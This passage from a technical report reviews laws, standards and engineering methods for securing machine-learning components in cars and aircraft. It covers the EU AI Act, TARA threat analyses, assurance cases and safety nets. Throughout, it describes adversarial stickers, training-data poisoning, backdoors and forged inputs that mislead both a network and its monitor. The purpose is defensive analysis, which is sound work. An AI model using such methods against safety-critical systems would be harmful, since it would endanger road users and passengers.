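Article 15 would settle several of the arguments about scope. The sticker is an input designed to make the model err, and the article makes no exception for physical means. The list also includes pre-trained components, which an ordinary software bill of materials describes poorly. The labelling contractor is a harder case, because someone with permission to edit the labels may not be an "unauthorised" third party. But the article explicitly mentions data poisoning, so it is hard to believe that the legislators meant to leave that case out.

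A camera that sets a car's speed would plausibly count as a safety component, since the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people. But cars and aircraft come under the sector laws in Section B of Annex I, and under Article 2, nearly all of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply to AI in those products. Instead, the Act amends the sector laws to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules about AI safety components.

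For cars, the instruction is in the framework law on type approval and in the general vehicle safety law, where it concerns the rules for automated vehicles. It doesn't change UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies but can't rewrite alone. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act adds the instruction to the Basic Regulation, the law under which EASA works. EASA's 2025 proposal is the first large attempt to carry out the instruction.

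The duty therefore falls on those who write the rules, and they have more freedom in "taking into account" the requirements than they would in copying them. EASA could decide that existing security rules adequately address Article 15. Until the sector rules exist, a manufacturer of runway detectors can't infer its duties from the Act.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to both the AI Act and the aviation Basic Regulation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the adopted version took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even companies directly subject to Article 15 therefore do not have to comply with it yet.

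### Standards for all sectors

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), to show companies how to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Its scope follows the article closely and covers data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The "pr" marks a draft, and the Slovenian edition has a cover date of 1 July 2026.

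If the EU later publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard can be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. That presumption would not directly help car or aircraft manufacturers, because the Act exempts their products from the article that creates it. They could still use the standard as a source of methods. It may also influence the sector rules, since the Commission and EASA will want some interpretation of Article 15 to work from.

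ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already published its baseline, EN 304 223, a set of principles for securing an AI system throughout its life. The principles include evaluating threats, enabling human responsibility, and identifying, tracking and protecting assets. They are based on a 2025 British government code of practice, which also has principles on securing supply chains, documenting data, models and prompts, and disposing of models securely.

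Several of these principles address gaps in the vehicle standards. An analyst using the ETSI baseline would be more likely to list weights and training data as assets. The code advises treating a major model update as a new version and repeating the security tests, which is a sensible rule for retraining. Its principle on disposal would cover the weights in a scrapped runway detector.

The ETSI baseline is also the better choice for a car's voice assistant. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper does not yet cover language models, and Article 15 covers prompt injection only by implication, as an input designed to cause an error. But a baseline for every kind of AI system can't be used to estimate how likely an injected instruction is to open a car's doors, or how severe that would be, so the manufacturer still needs the TARA.

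ISO/IEC 27090, an international guide to security threats against AI systems, was a draft in 2025. It would help engineers recognise threats such as evasion, poisoning and model extraction, but because it is guidance, it would give auditors no requirements to check.

Another project, ISO/IEC 26160, belongs to the Common Criteria scheme, which separates the security claims for a product from a laboratory's evaluation of whether the product meets them. Car makers that buy the same network could share one evaluation, at least until the supplier retrains the network. Laboratories would need an agreed set of attacks for testing. Otherwise, two laboratories could test the same network with different adversarial stickers and reach opposite conclusions.

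| Document | Attacks it names | Status in October 2026 | Effect on makers of aircraft or cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Evasion, poisoning, oracle attacks, model extraction | Published guidance, with a successor in draft | Applies if EASA brings it into a project |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Cybersecurity not covered, as EASA told RTCA | Proposal | None yet |
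| ISO/PAS 8800 | Attacks are not among the causes in its scope | Published | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Indirect, through sector rules |
| *prEN 18282* | The same as Article 15 | Draft when its July edition appeared | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Threats to AI systems in general | Published | Voluntary |

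### Duplicate work

A company that follows several of these documents will do some work twice. For example, under Part-IS, the supplier or manufacturer assesses whether intruders or staff could poison the runway detector's data by altering the training images. Under IS-01, the applicant assesses poisoning again as a risk to the product. EASA acknowledges the overlap by describing the second assessment as additional to the considerations at organisational level.

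One assessment covers who can reach the server, and the other covers what altered images could make the aircraft do. But both need the same list of data sources, storage locations and people with access. The company can prepare that list once and use it in both, provided the supplier's contract allows the manufacturer to see it.

A supplier that sells the same network to different industries faces more duplication. Suppose the sign recogniser's supplier also sells a city a version that recognises vehicles and pedestrians, to control traffic lights. The AI Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk, so Article 15 will apply directly to this version from December 2027. The supplier could follow the finished version of prEN 18282 for the city and ISO/SAE 21434 for the car maker, and describe the same poisoning attack in two risk assessments with different scales.

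EU law can reduce such duplication for other products. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most connected products, and a high-risk AI product that meets them can, under certain conditions, also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. But the Cyber Resilience Act excludes type-approved vehicles and certified aviation equipment, so this arrangement does not apply to a Regulation 155 approval or a DO-326A assessment.

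Sharing test results between safety and security is possible but riskier. In the concept paper, EASA lets applicants estimate a model's error rate in operation by adding a margin for unfamiliar data to its error rate on known data. If a detector misplaces the runway in 0.5% of known images and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, the estimate is 0.7%. EASA notes that such figures are averages. They are valid only if the new images come from the same kind of conditions as the known ones, but an attacker picks the conditions in which the detector fails.

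Redundancy has the same problem. EASA wants applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. If two different networks each misplace the runway in 1% of images and their accidental errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 0.01% of images, which is good evidence for the safety case. But if one pair of painted lines misleads both networks, both will be wrong on every approach to that runway.

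The applicant can avoid running separate test programmes by including attacks in the tests it already plans. EASA's guidance on verifying a trained model refers to adversarial cases, and EASA cites the same guidance under IS-03. One series of tests with false runway markings could therefore support both the learning evidence and the security evidence, provided the security engineers choose the markings and record how much effort they needed.

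## Engineering methods proposed to close the gaps

Engineers and researchers have proposed additions to the standards while the committees work on the next editions. These include lists of AI attacks for the threat analysis, assurance levels for AI, structured safety arguments, and simple functions that correct or limit a model. Most of this work addresses accidental errors, so engineers have to check whether it also works against attackers before using it for security.

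### Adding AI attacks to a TARA

The easiest addition is a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, such as ATLAS, published by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. ATLAS groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage. The techniques include building a substitute model, poisoning training data, compromising a supplier of models, and altering the physical surroundings that a model senses.

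An analyst can use the catalogue at two points in a TARA. When listing assets, the analyst asks what an attacker would need to reach to use each technique, which identifies weights, labels and pre-trained networks as assets. When looking for attack paths, the analyst goes through the techniques stage by stage and records any that could lead to a damage scenario. Analysts already consult other lists when looking for attack paths. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) bases its attack trees on the vehicle's architecture, the threat list in UN Regulation 155, published software vulnerabilities and taxonomies of vehicle attacks.

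ATLAS doesn't rate how hard a technique would be to use against a particular car, so the analyst still has to rate that difficulty on the usual feasibility scales, which are unstable.

### TARA+AD and TARA 2.0

Other researchers have changed the TARA itself to suit automated driving. TARA+, from 2019, accounts for the driver's ability to control the car after an attack, which doesn't help when a car has no driver. TARA+AD is a 2023 doctoral thesis by Loskin at the University of Jyväskylä on threat analysis for automated driving. According to Benyahya and colleagues, it clearly documents how to carry out the standard procedure, but the resulting assessment remained confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the assessment identified any attacks on trained models.

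TARA 2.0 is meant for vehicles that drive themselves, either within stated conditions (Level 4) or anywhere (Level 5). It makes three main changes.

The method takes privacy more seriously. The baseline that Benyahya and colleagues compare it with calculates impact as

I = 10 × (safety + financial) + operational + privacy

where each term is 0, 1, 10 or 100. A major privacy impact on its own gives 10, which the baseline classes as negligible. TARA 2.0 lets the weights vary and sets the one for privacy according to how sensitive the data are, how easily somebody could link them to a person, and what protections exist. In the worked example, the same attack path then has a moderate impact.

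It also adds the automation level to the five factors of the attack-potential method. In an example with false satellite-navigation data, the attack feasibility could rise from medium to high if the vehicle were Level 5 instead of Level 4, because no operator could step in.

Finally, the experts score their own objectivity by rating their certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality from 0 to 1. A three-dimensional plot shows the average alongside impact and feasibility. Benyahya and colleagues give priority to risks with a high objectivity score, which is a problem for little-studied attacks. Suppose the experts score a forged navigation signal at 0.9, 1, 1 and 0.5, and a sticker on a road sign at 0.4, 1, 0 and 0.5. The averages are 0.85 and 0.48, so the sticker gets lower priority because the experts know less about it. A low score would be more useful as a reason to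 test the attack.

TARA 2.0 has eleven classes of threat, which combine the security categories of Microsoft's STRIDE method with the privacy categories of another method, LINDDUN. None of these classes is specific to a misled or poisoned model. Microsoft's tool generated 550 threats for the driving computer of a Level 4 vehicle, and the researchers filtered and grouped them into 40 scenarios. They acknowledge that the tool's automotive template does not fully cover autonomous driving.

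### One scenario, three analyses

Suppose a driverless taxi uses the sign recogniser, and the damage scenario is that the taxi drives at 80 km/h down a street with a 30 km/h limit. Nobody has compared the methods on this example, so the table gives a judgement of what a competent analyst would probably find with each one.

| Finding | Ordinary TARA | TARA 2.0 | TARA with an AI attack catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
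| Forged speed-limit message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replaced model file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody on board to brake | Not in the feasibility rating | Yes | Not in the feasibility rating |
| Sticker on the sign | Only if the analyst treats the sign as a data source | Same | Yes |
| Poisoned training pictures | Only if the analyst includes the supplier's servers | Same | Yes |
| Stolen weights used to design the sticker | Theft and misreading probably stay separate | Same | Yes |

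Theft of the model's weights best shows why the catalogue is useful. In an ordinary TARA, an analyst may drop the theft because it harms no road user by itself. An analyst who follows the catalogue's stages would record a single attack path with a severe impact, in which the attacker buys a used camera, reads out the weights, uses them to design a sticker on a computer, and puts the sticker on a road sign. If the weights are easy to read out, the manufacturer can no longer count points for confidential knowledge when it rates the feasibility of the sticker attack.

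To rate such paths, a 2023 method by Ghosh and colleagues adds one factor for the robustness of the AI and another for mitigation. Benyahya and colleagues, who summarise the method, object that the extra factors complicate the calculation. The complication seems worthwhile for a camera function, because none of the usual factors measures how easily the network goes wrong. But the robustness figure would have to come from deliberate attacks, not from random noise.

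### AI-DAL

Cox (2024) wrote *AI-DAL* for the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security. The proposal adapts aviation's design assurance levels for software to the security of AI systems in general. In aviation, the level depends on what a failure would do to the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. Cox replaces these with the larger system that the AI belongs to, the organisation that runs it, and the people and society it affects.

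| Level | Worst consequence if the AI system fails |
|---|---|
| A | Physical harm to people, including death; civil unrest; legal or financial collapse |
| B | Significant economic, social or emotional harm; failure of a larger mission-critical system; an organisational failure with significant effects on society |
| C | Economic, social or emotional harm; failure of a larger non-critical system; failure of the organisation |
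| D | Inconvenience to users; the organisation's costs from incidents or from stolen models and data |
| E | No impact |

The AI-DAL does not depend on the type of attack or its likelihood, so the sign recogniser is Level A however it is attacked. This avoids the worst problem with the automotive assurance levels, under which a sticker may get less rigorous treatment because it counts as a physical attack.

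However, almost everything that moves a vehicle is Level A too. A parking assistant that could bruise somebody's leg gets the same level as a runway detector, although the aviation scale that Cox starts from puts minor injuries at Level C. A manufacturer with twenty learned components would probably have to rate most of them Level A, so the ratings would be little help in deciding where to spend money. That decision matters because safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software, according to estimates Cox cites.

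Cox proposes that developers write a certification plan and keep traceable records of how they met the requirements for their level. The larger gap is that she does not specify those requirements or what the plan must contain. Two companies could agree that a runway detector is Level A, and then one could spend six months testing attacks against it while the other reviews its code. Cox reports no trial of the scheme.

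### Assurance cases that include attackers

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. A joint case covers accidents and attacks in the same argument, which exposes evidence that covers only one of them. For the runway detector, the safety and security engineers may both rely on the comparison with the radio altimeter. A reviewer can then see that both claims depend on the same tests, and ask whether those tests included an attack with painted lines that leave the height correct.

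The most detailed recent aviation example is a report for the FAA by engineers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, build their argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software standards. There are three:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
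- **Correctness:** the product does what the specification says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft through the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the system gets the highest design assurance level.

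Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network because nobody can trace its weights to individual requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and require a mitigation for each, either in the component or in the system that receives its output. They note that such a list is hard to prove complete.

This argument hardly covers attacks. The training data must include all known "non-adversarial" variations of the input, so the requirement does not cover images designed to mislead the network. The Intent argument is also supposed to ensure that the development data contain no malicious samples, but the engineers prescribe no way of showing this because they leave the evidence for every premise to the applicant. Given the experiments with backdoors, this premise is probably one of the hardest to support.

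One proposed rule, which would help a little, requires the data used to develop the network to be logically independent of the data used for the final check. A poisoned network then can't score higher by reproducing false labels, but a backdoor could still pass because the data for the final check won't contain its trigger.

The structure could cover attacks with little change. An applicant could add an attacker painting a false centreline to the list of failure conditions, and the Innocuity argument would then need to include a mitigation. The GE engineers have shown where such a claim would go, but they have not tried to support one.

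Scoring schemes handle adversarial attacks less well. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines manual reviews and automated checks into a weighted score out of 100, where 90 or more means "Optimal Assurance". Its robustness tests cover blur, noise and partly hidden objects but not adversarial scenarios. This omission is odd because the case study is a network that recognises military vehicles from surveillance aircraft, and people on the ground have a strong motive to fool it. Even if resistance to attack were added with a weight of 10%, a model that failed it completely could still score 90.

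### Safety nets

Engineers can surround a network with simpler safeguards instead of proving that it is correct. A **run-time monitor** checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation and rejects suspicious ones. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), an ETH Zürich thesis, studied such checks for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway, and included adversarial attacks among the problems to consider. Engineers can also let a conventional function override the network or limit what it can do.

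A **safety net**, as researchers at the German Aerospace Center use the term, is an override with an unusually strong guarantee. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to simplified versions of ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots or drones how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X looks up its advice in tables that need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 MB. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the tables, tested them on every situation in the tables, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system would check these stored corrections first and use the network only if the situation isn't among them.

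| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct on their own | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the right advice in every listed situation, no matter how many errors the network makes. A less accurate network only requires a longer list of corrections. The system took less than 0.1 milliseconds to produce an answer on an ordinary workstation processor, and ACAS X requires one answer per second.

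The method works because the researchers had a complete list of possible inputs and the correct answer to each. Real distances and angles vary continuously, so the system rounds them to the nearest listed situation, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by this rounding. The full ACAS X is also much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the drone version has about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in each part of their simplified version.

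The runway detector and the sign recogniser can't have a safety net of this kind because a camera has far too many possible inputs. The network in the GE study takes an image of just 8 × 16 grey values. If each value had only 256 levels, there would be 256¹²⁸ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible images, and nobody has a table of correct answers for them.

Where it does apply, the method has a security benefit that the researchers do not discuss. The exhaustive check covers every input the network can receive, including any that triggers a backdoor. It would therefore reveal and correct the backdoor's wrong answers, whoever planted it. The developer still has to protect the original table, because the check uses it as the reference for correct answers, and sign the list of corrections along with the weights.

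### When the attacker deceives the model and its monitor together

The guarantee does not cover whether the inputs are true. If another aircraft is 300 feet above, but an attacker's forged transmission reports it 300 feet below, the list of corrections and the network both receive the false position. The system may then advise a climb towards the real aircraft, even though that advice is correct according to the table for the position it was given.

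The GE design has a similar weakness, even though it has three cameras. It requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three corrections disagree for ten consecutive cycles, which would catch some accidental errors. However, a false centreline on the runway would be in view of all three cameras, and if the networks all follow it, their corrections will agree and the rule will not alert the crew. An attacker who misled only two of the networks in the same way might also avoid the alarm, because the rule as written requires all three to disagree.

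A monitor that detects unfamiliar images might reject a crude false line, but an attacker can design one that resembles an ordinary line. The monitor might also accept a real but misleading marking, such as a centreline left over from an old runway layout, because it looks like any other centreline.

A sufficiently accurate monitor still protects against an attack through the camera if it uses a different source, such as satellite or inertial positioning, because the attacker then has to falsify both sources at once and keep them consistent.

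The other is a limit that applies whatever the camera shows. Suppose the aircraft rolls along a 45-metre-wide runway at 60 metres per second, and a simple function stops the camera's output from turning it more than 1° away from the runway's known heading. At that limit, the aircraft drifts sideways at about 1 metre per second and takes about 21 seconds to get from the centre to the edge. With a limit of 3°, it takes about 7 seconds. The limit gives the crew or another system time to detect the attack, which the limit itself doesn't do. It also restricts genuine corrections, so an engineer can't just choose the smallest angle.

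The function that enforces the limit must get the runway's heading from a source other than the camera, because otherwise an attacker who manipulates the images could move the limit too. The equivalent for the sign recogniser is a rule that a sign alone may never raise the car's speed. This rule works without a second sensor or a check that the image is genuine.

### Documented use

The published evidence consists mostly of research projects and demonstrations. TARA 2.0 has the clearest link to vehicles that companies intend to operate. It was developed in ULTIMO, an EU-funded project on Level 4 public transport, with help from vehicle manufacturers and transport operators, who confirmed that the three-dimensional plot made it easier to rank risks. But the ordinary TARA was applied to a real vehicle and TARA 2.0 to a general reference design, so some of the extra risks TARA 2.0 identified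 may come from the different system rather than the better method.

Confidentiality makes it hard to know what carmakers do internally. Most companies already adapt the TARA, according to the earlier gap analysis by Grimm and colleagues. Some may have added attacks on machine-learning models without publishing anything about it.

Avionics firms and authorities have published more, but these publications also describe studies. Valentin describes two reports on design assurance for neural networks that EASA wrote with Daedalean in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the FAA followed with a report, also developed with Daedalean, on camera-based landing guidance for light aircraft. The GE report continues this work, but its runway system is hypothetical, its images come from a flight simulator, and it carries a notice that it does not constitute FAA policy. Paul and colleagues also list studies that applied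 the Overarching Properties to conventional products, including an auxiliary power unit and software that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area.

Christensen and colleagues have released their networks, corrections and code so other engineers can repeat the check, which earlier work on safety nets did not allow. They have not yet run the system on avionics hardware. Sridhar and colleagues took advice from specialists in airborne systems but carried out only part of their own certification process, which they found lacked a structured way to handle updates after certification. None of these teams reports that an authority approved a vehicle or aircraft based on its method.
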